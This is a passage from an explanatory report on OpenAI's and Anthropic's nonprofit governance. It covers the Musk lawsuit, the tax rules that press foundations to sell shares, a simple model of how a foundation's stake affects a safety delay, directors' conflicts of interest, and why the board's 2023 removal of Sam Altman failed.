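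OpenAI also pointed out that most of Musk's money had passed through donor-advised funds, accounts whose sponsor legally owns the money and takes the donor's advice on where to send it. The judge decided that this did not deprive Musk of standing to sue, partly because a different rule would leave no one to enforce the terms of many charitable gifts. She left for trial the question of whether he had attached the two conditions to his gifts.

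On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The verdict concerned only the deadline, so it did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust.

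The Free Press Journal gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Each period normally starts when the person suing discovers, or should have discovered, the wrong. For a suit filed in August 2024, the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022. Musk said he did not understand what had happened until 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public. But Altman had sent him a term sheet for the for-profit subsidiary in 2018 and a draft announcement in 2019, and in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

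These deadlines make it harder to stop a charity from drifting away from its purpose. In 2019 the subsidiary had a cap on profits and OpenAI promised to put the mission first, so a donor who sued then might have had a weak case. By the time the evidence was stronger, the deadline had passed. California's attorney general has ten years to bring a charitable trust case, so the office is better suited to challenging gradual changes.

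Even if Musk had sued on time, he would have been an imperfect representative of the public. His company competes with OpenAI, and he had bid $97.4 billion to acquire it. In April 2026, OpenAI asked both attorneys general to investigate what it called his "improper and anti-competitive" conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). At trial it argued that he had "unclean hands", a defence based on his own misconduct, because he had tried to hire away its employees for a rival business. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors did not need to consider this argument. A disinterested donor might have been more convincing, but few would pay for years of litigation.

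The suit did reveal information that the attorneys general had not made public. Brockman wrote in private notes in November 2017 that it would "be wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. In 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered in an email whether OpenAI's large donors knew of its commercial plans. The trial also produced sworn testimony about Altman's removal in 2023 and the work of the Safety and Security Committee.

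Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and his lawyers were preparing the appeal in late May (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). The appeal may have to wait, because federal appeals usually begin only after the trial court has dealt with every claim, and Musk's antitrust claims remained for a possible second phase. He may also struggle to overturn the verdict. Appeals courts seldom disturb findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said that substantial evidence supported the verdict (The Decoder, 2026).

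Her ruling on standing may help other donors, but other courts need not follow one trial judge's reading of California law. It would be of limited use against the OpenAI Foundation in future, because the Foundation's wealth now comes from its shares in OpenAI. It has little need for new donors who might attach conditions to their gifts and later enforce them.

### A trust with no beneficiaries

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust lacks even this kind of public supervision. Judges traditionally refused to recognise a private trust without beneficiaries, because nobody could hold the trustees to its purpose. Charitable trusts were an exception, since the attorney general could enforce them. Delaware's purpose trust statute solves this problem by letting the trust document name who can enforce it. An attorney general's authority over charities would not normally extend to such a trust.

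The company and its larger, longer-standing stockholders can enforce Anthropic's trust, but they have more reason to sue an overzealous trustee than a passive one. If the trustees elect directors who stop a profitable product, stockholders could argue that the trustees have strayed from the trust's purpose, which Morley and colleagues describe as combining the pursuit of profit with the mission. If the trustees simply re-elect whichever directors the managers like, stockholders have little to complain about. The company could sue, but its board would have to authorise the suit, and the trustees elect most of the board.

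If nobody sues, the trust remains valid and the trustees carry on, because no court reviews their work on its own initiative. Statutes like Delaware's commonly let a judge appoint an enforcer if the trust document names none, but this helps little when the named enforcers choose not to act. The trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution, whose narrow powers are meant to keep the trust under Delaware's courts and law. The remaining check is the trustees themselves, who serve one-year terms and can decline to reappoint a passive colleague.

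### Rules that press a foundation to sell or spend

Two federal tax rules make it costly for a private foundation to hold a large stake in one company. Neither applies to public charities, which are organisations that get broad public support or do certain kinds of work, such as running a school. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation has not been a private foundation for tax purposes, and has filed its returns as a public charity.

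The business-holdings rule, introduced in 1969 and now section 4943 of the tax code, limits a foundation and its insiders to a combined 20% of a company's voting stock. A foundation that receives a larger stake as a gift usually has five years to reduce it. After that it owes a tax of 10% of the value of the excess, and 200% if it still has not sold the excess.

If the OpenAI Foundation were a private foundation, reducing its 26% stake to 20% would probably not be enough. The tax regulations normally measure voting stock by the power to elect directors, and at OpenAI only the Class N stock carries that power. The Foundation might therefore have to give up control of the board.

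In 2018 Congress created an exception that suited Newman's Own, the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation. A private foundation may now keep a company if it owns all the voting stock, did not buy it, and receives all the company's net operating income. The company must also operate independently of the foundation's major donors and their families, and most of the foundation's directors must not be directors or officers of the company. The OpenAI Foundation would fail at least two of these conditions, because outside investors are entitled to part of OpenAI's profits and most of the Foundation's directors sit on the company's board.

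The payout rule, section 4942, requires a private foundation to spend about 5% of the value of its investments each year on its charitable purposes. Not For Private Gain put the value of the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. If the rule applied to the Foundation, it would have to spend about $10 billion a year at that value. Unless OpenAI paid very large dividends, the Foundation would have to sell shares, borrow or give shares away to do so. Because the Foundation is a public charity, the rule doesn't apply and it can choose how quickly to spend.

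The Foundation could lose this status. A charity that qualifies through public support must usually show that about a third of its support over five years came from the public or government, although as little as a tenth can be enough if other facts are favourable. The calculation includes dividends but not gains from selling shares. If OpenAI paid the Foundation $1 billion in dividends over five years and the public gave it $50 million, public support would be less than 5% of the total. The Foundation would then have to qualify as a public charity on another ground, or be subject to both of the rules for private foundations.

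Tax law also gave OpenAI's managers a reason to want less nonprofit control. A charity can lose its tax exemption if it operates for private benefit, and a nonprofit that runs a business with wealthy investors can easily be suspected of doing so. According to the January 2026 court order, a restructuring plan that Altman shared with Microsoft in February 2022 included removing the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk".

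The duty to diversify comes from state law and applies to public charities too. Nearly every state, including California and Delaware, has adopted a version of the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act. The act requires a charity to diversify its investments unless special circumstances mean that not diversifying would better serve its purposes. A fund with almost all its money in one AI company is not diversified. If OpenAI's shares fell by half, the Foundation would lose nearly $100 billion that it could have spent on its mission.

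The act does not cover assets that a charity holds mainly to carry out its purpose, which describes the Class N stock well. That defence is weaker for the 26% stake, which the Foundation does not need in order to appoint OpenAI's board. The Foundation's directors could argue that the shares' votes help protect the company's directors from dismissal, or that selling such a large holding quickly would bring a poor price. An attorney general is most likely to test those arguments. If the Foundation did sell most of its shares, it would have much less money at stake whenever a release was delayed.

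## Does owning shares make a foundation favour growth over safety?

Almost everything the OpenAI Foundation owns is a claim on OpenAI. In its first tax filing since the restructuring, it listed about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity at the end of 2025 and about $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The total of $167 billion makes it the largest American charity by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times's report on the filing. The nonprofit started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and awarded about $41 million in grants during the year.

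A 5% fall in the equity would cost the Foundation about $7 billion, some 170 times those grants. Shares in a listed technology company can fall that far in a day. The Foundation has since increased its grants. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing, puts its new commitments at $1 billion over the previous eight months, with several hundred million dollars already paid. A 5% fall would still cost about seven times those commitments.

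The OpenAI Foundation's stake has probably grown in value even though it has shrunk as a share of the company. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. Not For Private Gain calculates that the stake fell from 26% to about 22% if all of that money bought new shares. Deutscher reported a further round that November (*OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). At the reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 22% stake would be worth about $275 billion.

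OpenAI presents the link between its share price and the Foundation's wealth as an advantage. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote as chair of OpenAI's board that commercial success would raise the value of the nonprofit's stake and so pay for its philanthropy. But anything that lowers the share price, including a decision to hold back a product, leaves the Foundation less for grants. It has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", which means preparing society for the risks of AI. At the end of 2025 it could have raised that sum by selling about 18% of its equity, but at half the share price it would have needed to sell about 36%.

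Some nonprofit leaders want to weaken this link. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, is pressing the Foundation to diversify in case AI valuations collapse. Its members also point to the 1990s, when California let nonprofit health insurers become for-profit companies. The charitable money went to new institutions, such as the California Endowment, whose boards were separate from the insurers'. Those boards could concentrate on giving money away, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's board must also decide when to slow down the company that supplies the money.

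### A simple model of a delay

The stake's effect on a safety decision depends on how the directors weigh losses to their own charity against harm to other people. The numbers in the model below are invented for illustration and are not estimates of the risks at OpenAI.

Suppose a company can release an AI model now or spend three months fixing it. Releasing it now carries a probability p of a disaster that would cost the company L dollars and do H dollars of harm to outsiders. The delay would remove that risk but lower the company's value by c dollars. A foundation owns a fraction s of the company and can order the delay. The foundation would give up w dollars of its own wealth to avert one dollar of harm to outsiders.

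Delaying costs the foundation its share of the lost value, which is sc. In return, the foundation avoids an expected loss of psL on its shares. Outsiders avoid expected harm of pH, which is worth pwH to the foundation. It therefore orders the delay when:

p(sL + wH) > sc

Suppose s is 0.26, as it was at OpenAI's restructuring. Suppose also that the delay would cost the company $10 billion, and that a disaster would cost the company $100 billion and outsiders $500 billion.

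| Who decides | Delays when the chance of disaster is above |
| --- | --- |
| An investor who cares only about money | 10% |
| A foundation that would give up 2 cents to avert a dollar of harm (w = 0.02) | about 7.2% |
| A body that weighs all costs and harms equally | about 1.7% |
| A foundation that would give up a dollar to avert a dollar of harm (w = 1) | about 0.5% |
| A guardian with no shares that cares at all about outsiders | 0% |

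The investor's threshold does not depend on the size of the stake, because a larger stake increases the losses from delay and from disaster in the same proportion. The threshold is also well below 100%. Disasters reduce profits, so even a company that cares only about profit will spend some money on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one reason for this. Businesses that build products on an AI model bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay the provider more for access to a safer one. This gives the provider a stronger reason to prevent harm to customers than harm to people who buy nothing from either company.

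Suppose the chance of disaster is 5%. Releasing the model now would cost the company and outsiders an expected $30 billion in total, three times the cost of the delay. The foundation with w = 0.02 still releases it, because the delay would cost the foundation $2.6 billion and is worth only $1.8 billion to it. It gives outsiders' losses so little weight compared with the value of its shares that it behaves almost like an investor.

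The gap widens as disasters get worse, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth, while the harm it can do to others has no such limit. If H were $5 trillion instead of $500 billion, a body that weighed everything equally would delay at a risk of about 0.2%. The foundation with w = 0.02 would delay only if the risk passed about 2.1%, which is about ten times as high.

Altruistic directors could arrive at a value of w as low as 0.02. The Foundation plans to fund research on Alzheimer's disease, among other things. If its directors believe that each dollar of grants does $50 worth of good, they should give up a dollar only to avert at least $50 of harm, which makes w equal to 0.02. Directors who expect more good from their grants will be more reluctant to sacrifice the shares that pay for them.

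This reasoning assumes that the lost dollar would otherwise have become a useful grant. The Foundation has far more money than it currently knows how to spend, so losing $2.6 billion need not cancel any grant for years. *USD1 billion is not enough OpenAI Foundation must start*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if a charity struggles to spend a modest part of $150 billion well, it would find doing the same with trillions much harder. If so, the last dollars in the stake do much less good than the first, and the directors should be willing to give up more of them for safety. But they could still mistakenly value every lost dollar as if it would have gone to their best project.

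### Too much caution

Owning shares can also correct a bias towards too much caution. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected loss from releasing the model is $6 billion, less than the $10 billion cost of the delay. A foundation with w = 1 still orders the delay, because it counts all of the harm to outsiders but only its own 26% of the cost. The other shareholders pay the remaining $7.4 billion.

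The condition for a delay can also be written as p > c / (L + (w/s)H), so the result depends on the ratio of w to s. When w equals s, the foundation uses the same threshold as a body that weighs everything equally. A foundation with a 26% stake would have to be willing to give up 26 cents to avert a dollar of harm. One that would give up only 2 cents would need a 2% stake to reach the same threshold. The right stake differs between foundations because it depends on how much the directors care about outsiders, which nobody can observe directly.

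A guardian with no stake bears none of the cost of a delay, so in this model any risk at all justifies one. That is partly because the model leaves out the harm a delay can do to outsiders, for instance if doctors would have used the product to diagnose patients sooner. Suppose the public would lose $5 billion of benefits during the three months. A guardian without shares would then delay only if the chance of disaster were above 1%. A body that weighed everything equally would now require a risk of 2.5%, because it would also count the company's losses. The guardian would therefore still be too cautious.

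Excessive caution can undermine safety too. Other investors may stop funding a company whose guardian keeps sacrificing their money, and a less careful rival may then take its place. Fried and Reiter warn that self-appointed guardians can damage the mission as well as the investors' returns. Owning shares gives a guardian some reason to notice this damage before investors stop funding the company.

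OpenAI's mission-only clause requires directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security issues, and the Foundation is a stockholder. A director who followed the clause strictly would therefore ignore the value of the Foundation's shares. But some directors may believe that the Foundation's grants advance the mission. They could then count the $2.6 billion as lost medical research, and the value of the shares would again affect their decision.

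### Rights that pay only after a tenfold rise

The $26.8 billion in rights to further shares is a warrant that the Foundation received in the restructuring. According to OpenAI, the Foundation receives shares under the warrant only if the share price has risen more than tenfold when the warrant expires after 15 years. The further the price is above that level, the more shares it receives. A tenfold rise requires gains of almost 17% a year for 15 years. At 16% a year, the price would reach a little over nine times its starting level, and the Foundation would receive nothing from the warrant.

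Payments of this kind reward risk. Suppose a company's shares cost $1 each and its managers can choose between two plans. Under the cautious plan, the shares will certainly be worth $9 in 15 years. Under the bold plan, they have an even chance of being worth $16 or nothing, for an average of $8. An ordinary shareholder who cares about the average prefers the cautious plan.

An owner might also hold rights that pay the amount by which the share price exceeds $10. Each right would pay nothing after the cautious plan's ninefold rise, just as in bankruptcy, but an average of $3 under the bold plan. An owner with 100 ordinary shares and 40 of these rights would expect $900 from the cautious plan and $920 from the bold one, despite the bold plan's even chance of losing everything.

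The warrant's effect on the Foundation depends on how many shares it covers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, pointed out that OpenAI had promised "significant" additional equity without saying how much. The warrant made up only 16% of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025, so its financial interests probably still lie mostly in its ordinary shares, on which it would lose a lot if the company failed. The warrant would matter most if the share price were close to the tenfold level near the end of the 15 years, because one very successful product could then determine whether the Foundation received anything from the warrant.

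Before 2025, the nonprofit was entitled to the profits above the investors' caps, so it had an even larger interest in extreme success. Mowshowitz objected that it gave up most of its interest in OpenAI's profits in the restructuring, and Transformer reported his view that a fair exchange would have left it with more than half of the shares. A stake that large might have given it more money for grants but made it less cautious. In the model, increasing the stake from 26% to 50% raises the threshold of a foundation with w = 0.02 from 7.2% to 8.3%. Removing the caps also gave the other investors more to gain from pushing for extreme success, because they now share in it without limit.

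### The directors' own interests

Some of the Foundation's directors have money of their own, separate from the Foundation's, that depends on OpenAI. Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors serving in early September 2026 had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The six were still a majority after Paul Christiano's appointment later that month brought the board to eleven.

Three of the directors run companies that buy from OpenAI and build on its models or use them in their business. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, is chief executive of Sierra, which makes customer-service chatbots. David Vélez runs Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, and Robin Vince runs the American bank BNY. A fourth director, Adam D'Angelo, heads Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.

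Sam Altman has reportedly taken no shares in OpenAI. When Vanity Fair asked him about a possible fall in its share price, he replied, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). But his other investments give him a financial interest in OpenAI's growth. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by campaigners who think the restructuring failed to protect the mission, cites court filings and press reports that he holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The largest holding is about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has been in talks to sell OpenAI electricity. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also own shares in Cerebras, a chip maker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring.

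The campaigners call this self-dealing. The holdings alone do not show that anyone put private profit ahead of OpenAI's mission, but the House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

Customers and suppliers have different interests in a delay. A company that sells OpenAI chips or electricity earns more when OpenAI trains and runs more models, and it usually loses little if one of them hurts somebody. If a long pause cut the value of Altman's outside holdings by 1%, he would lose more than $20 million, a more personal loss than any fall in the Foundation's endowment.

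A customer may want new models sooner, but it also suffers when they go wrong. A bank that uses OpenAI's models has good reason to worry that a model will leak account details or help thieves break into its systems. Vélez and Vince might therefore be more careful than a pure investor about risks to banks. Their business interests give them less reason to worry about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

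Directors with a conflict of interest can recuse themselves from a vote. But if all six directors with a conflict did so on a decision about OpenAI's growth, only five of the eleven directors would remain. OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders can't tell when a director must recuse themselves. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, is not one of the six, which is one reason to give that committee the decision instead of the full board.

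### What charitable ownership changes

Defenders of foundation ownership can point out that nobody at a charity personally keeps the gains on its shares. An investor deciding whether to launch a risky model may be thinking about getting richer, while a charity director is thinking about the people the money could help, such as Alzheimer's patients. Removing the strong temptation of personal profit probably makes directors more willing to listen to arguments about harm.

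The Foundation's charitable purpose does not remove the conflict, because people can strongly want money for good causes too. Giving up money that could pay for a cure is harder to justify than giving up an investor's profits. The Foundation has also hired people to lead its grant programmes, and their budgets rise and fall with OpenAI's value, so they could hope that the next launch goes ahead without being greedy.

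A richer Foundation can also do more for safety. Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, said the Foundation would pay for independent tests of AI models, stronger industry standards and research on detecting safety problems early. It is also funding work on detecting and preventing biological threats, which could protect people from any company's models. A delay at OpenAI would not protect people from a rival's dangerous model, so in some cases grants could prevent more harm than a delay would.

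In the model, a 5% chance of disaster means $25 billion of expected harm to outsiders, which the delay would avert at a cost to the foundation of $2.6 billion. If the foundation released the AI model without delay and spent the $2.6 billion on safety work instead, each dollar would have to avert almost $10 of expected harm to do as well. Some grants might achieve that, but the Foundation could order the delay and still have well over $100 billion for safety work.

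The foundation's grants may also support less scrutiny of OpenAI than they appear to, because researchers who rely on money from OpenAI's largest charitable shareholder may hesitate to publish results that would lower the company's share price. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a $2 million grant programme for research on AI's harms. Some critics called it "grantwashing", the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported, because they feared it would compromise researchers and discourage independent work.

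A better defence is that the Foundation can hold its shares for the long term. It has no clients who want their money back next year, and because it is still a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, it has no minimum annual payout to meet. If a delay lowers the total value of the company's shares by $10 billion and $8 billion of that is later recovered, an owner that never planned to sell loses only its share of the remaining $2 billion. In the model, counting only this lasting loss cuts the threshold of a foundation with w = 0.02 from 7.2% to about 1.4%. Long-term ownership is also one of the main arguments for the older foundation-owned companies in Europe.

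An owner can wait out a fall in the share price only if the loss is temporary. If customers move to a rival during the three months and never return, the Foundation loses as much as any other shareholder. AI developers often talk as if they were in a race where a short delay can cause a lasting loss. In August 2026, Altman expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year, and a director who shares his view might think that a few months matter more than the following decades. The warrant also has an expiry date, so the Foundation cannot wait indefinitely on that part of its holdings.

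A permanent owner's values can change too. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the gradual loss of a company's social mission under market pressure and weak legal rules. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, applies the idea to AI companies. If each generation of the Foundation's directors picks successors slightly more comfortable with the company's growth, w could fall a little at a time without any director deciding to abandon the mission.

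## Why did the 2023 removal of OpenAI's chief executive fail?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but the removal failed within five days because almost everyone the company depended on wanted him back. It failed even though the board had the legal right to dismiss him and owed investors no duty to make a profit. Financial interest cannot explain the board's decision, because three of the four directors who voted for it were independent, and OpenAI's rules barred them from holding its shares.

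### Five days in November

Several directors left the nonprofit's board during 2023, and six remained that November. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo (the head of Quora), Helen Toner (an AI researcher at Georgetown University) and Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur). Sutskever later testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman.

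Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reports that Sutskever and the independent directors signed a document on November 16 that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They told Altman on a video call the next day. He testified that they accused him of not being consistently candid and refused to explain further. He warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop, according to courtroom reporting by Lopatto and Field (2026) in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

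The blog post gave the public the same reason: Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft, which had a 49% stake in the for-profit subsidiary, learned of the decision only minutes before the announcement. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company. That day Microsoft publicly promised to keep working with Murati and her team, but according to Fried and Reiter, it privately pressed the board to bring Altman back. Thrive Capital and other investors also campaigned for his return.

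OpenAI's senior managers told the directors that the company would not survive without Altman. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". A director, whom Sutskever later identified as Toner, answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. The answer was defensible, because the nonprofit's purpose was to benefit humanity and not to keep a company alive, but it gave employees no reason to stay. By Sutskever's account, the directors also talked with Anthropic's leaders that weekend about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles.

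By Sunday the board had lost the support of Murati, its interim chief executive. Text messages between her and Altman indicate that she had already rehired him. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research team and promised jobs to everyone else at OpenAI.

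On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the whole board resigned and Altman returned. Field puts the eventual number above 750. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal, which left only three directors defending it.

The board agreed to reinstate Altman as chief executive late on November 21, San Francisco time. He rejoined the board the following March. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings, but gave this up in 2024 because of antitrust concerns.

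### Why the directors acted

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the full report. According to the summary, the board dismissed Altman because he and the board had lost trust in each other, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The investigators concluded that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary.

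Taylor and Summers got their board seats through the settlement that brought Altman back, and outsiders can't check the investigators' reasoning without the report. Shivon Zilis, who had left the board earlier in 2023, testified that her greatest concern about the episode was the failure to tell the public what had really happened, according to the same live blog of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

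The sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which the jury decided because of a missed deadline, mostly supports the finding about trust. Robertson and colleagues reported that Toner said a pattern of behaviour, not any one action, had led to the dismissal. She had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, which did not surprise her because she was used to the board knowing little. She concluded that Altman did not want to help the board oversee him. McCauley had "real doubts" about whether the directors could trust what Altman told them, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

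Sutskever had collected his evidence in a 52-page memo at the board's request. He accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported.

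The directors were also unhappy about Altman's ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, which invested in other companies. Altman testified that he had held his position in the fund temporarily for tax reasons and had never received money from it. He told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy, and spoke of "misunderstandings" with the board. Quartz (2026) reported that he also called his removal an "incredible betrayal".

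Safety came up in the dispute mainly because Altman's honesty was in question. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She said she did not think he was telling the truth. David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, testified that a board should not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

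The review's distinction between trust and safety is less clear than it looks, because a board with no staff of its own judges safety largely from what managers tell it. If the board can't rely on the chief executive to say whether a model has had a safety review, it can't oversee safety either.

But the directors had not checked this accusation before they acted. Sutskever had heard it from Murati, and did not ask the executive whose advice Altman had allegedly misreported. In his deposition he admitted that he didn't know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety board.

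Personal conflict probably played a part too. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's, and Altman clashed with her over it. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish such a paper, and at one point supported removing her. Murati described her own complaints about Altman as "completely management related". Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may simply have disliked him.

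Dishonesty is still the best-supported explanation for Altman's removal, because four people who had worked with him gave similar accounts under oath. None of the four was neutral. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision they had lost their board seats over, and Murati and Sutskever had left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI.

### How the board lost

Investors had no vote on Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI had warned them in writing to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The board had authority over the company, but it could not compel researchers to work there or anyone to supply enough computing power to run its models, and the company was worth little without them. Altman's supporters therefore didn't need to prove that the dismissal was illegal.

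Microsoft provided OpenAI's computing power and had rights to its technology, so it could rebuild much of OpenAI inside its own business if the researchers came too. Earlier in 2023, Altman had told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. Zilis recalled Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, saying during the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Microsoft also had a reason to end the crisis quickly, because its share price had fallen on the news.

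Microsoft's offer of jobs made the employees' threat to resign believable. An engineer who resigns alone gives up her salary and perhaps some of her shares, and the company can replace her. Signing the letter carried much less risk. A signer would keep her job and shares if the board gave way, and could move to Microsoft with her colleagues and go on working for Altman if it refused. Each signature also made staying less attractive, because OpenAI would be worth little once most of its researchers had left. Customers in a bank run similarly withdraw their money because they expect others to do so.

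The dismissal also came while employees were waiting to sell some of their shares to outside investors, which they had had few chances to do before. After the board acted, investors began to pull out of the sale and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review.

After Altman returned, employees sold shares to Thrive in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Those shares might have been worthless if the board had refused to reinstate him. If OpenAI issued no new shares between the two valuations, an employee's $1 million stake would have grown to about $2.8 million.

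Some people signed for reasons other than money. Sutskever owned shares but testified that he had not worried about losing them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Murati thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Once collapse seemed likely, even people who shared the board's worries could decide that Altman's return was the safer choice.

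### Employees who are paid in shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI had protected its board from the wrong people. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales developed the theory of amoral drift for publicly traded companies. In their account, a shareholder who dislikes pollution may sell her shares to a bidder who plans to pollute, because her few shares will not decide the outcome and she does not feel responsible for it. Managers who fear such a takeover pollute first, to raise profits and keep the bidder away.

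As one remedy, Hart and Zingales consider a board that shareholders cannot replace, like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI already had one. According to the note, the board was defeated because OpenAI had created "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own valuable equity and whom the company cannot do without. A shareholder without a vote has little influence, but an engineer can still resign and a supplier can still cut off the servers.

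OpenAI had little choice but to pay employees partly in shares, because top researchers and computing power are expensive, young companies are short of cash, and banks rarely lend to them. But shares change which risks employees want the company to take. Suppose a launch has a 10% chance of ruining the company and a 90% chance of doubling its value. An engineer who receives only a salary has nothing to gain from the launch and might lose her job. A colleague who also has $2 million in shares has a strong reason to support it, because her shares would be worth $3.6 million on average if the launch went ahead.

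The theory explains the pressure on the board better than the employees' reasons. The employees were defending a chief executive rather than a dangerous product, and most knew almost nothing about the directors' complaints. The note presents its account of November 2023 as speculation.

Employees could also use the same power for safety. Anthropic's founders were former OpenAI employees, and researchers who objected to a dangerous release could threaten to leave, as their colleagues did over Altman. Paying them in shares makes that less likely, because carrying out the threat could lower the value of their own shares. That value has grown with OpenAI's valuation, which rose from $80 billion at the February 2024 sale to the $1.25 trillion that Deutscher reported in November 2026. But employees who have already become rich by selling shares have less to fear from a fall in the price.

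### Investors who can withhold the next payment

An investor without votes can still pressure a board by withholding money. Gad Weiss, whose work Fried and Reiter cite, points out that venture capitalists often release money in stages and can use the next payment to push a company to give safety a lower priority. Suppose an investor promises $10 billion in five yearly payments, and the company signs leases for data centres that it can afford only if all five arrive. After the second payment, the investor says the third depends on an earlier launch. The directors can legally refuse, but they would have to find $2 billion elsewhere or break the leases.

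SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had this kind of leverage over OpenAI's cap on investors' profits. It made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing its capped-profit subsidiary with a for-profit corporation that had no cap. Fried and Reiter conclude that this was apparently at least part of why OpenAI became a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's public explanation was that donations and capped profits could not cover the enormous cost of developing AGI, and that it needed to offer investors "conventional equity". Altman testified in 2026 that the company had by then raised about $175 billion.

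At the original maximum cap of 100 times the money invested, Microsoft could have earned $1.3 trillion on its $13 billion before the limit applied. An investor who joined when OpenAI was already worth hundreds of billions of dollars could hardly expect a hundredfold return, so a cap at that level would have cost it little. It may have objected more to the complexity. Anyone buying capped shares had to estimate both OpenAI's future profits and when those profits would start going to the nonprofit, which would have made the shares harder to price and sell, especially on a stock market.

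SoftBank set its terms before paying, and OpenAI's leaders proposed a restructuring that met them, so SoftBank did not have to overturn a board decision as Altman's supporters had in 2023. The part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control failed because the attorneys general opposed it. They could refuse because, unlike OpenAI's managers, they did not need SoftBank's money.

### Could a better-prepared board have won?

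The board's defeat in 2023 might mean that a board of this kind can never win against employees, a major partner and investors who all want the same thing, or only that these directors prepared badly and explained themselves badly.

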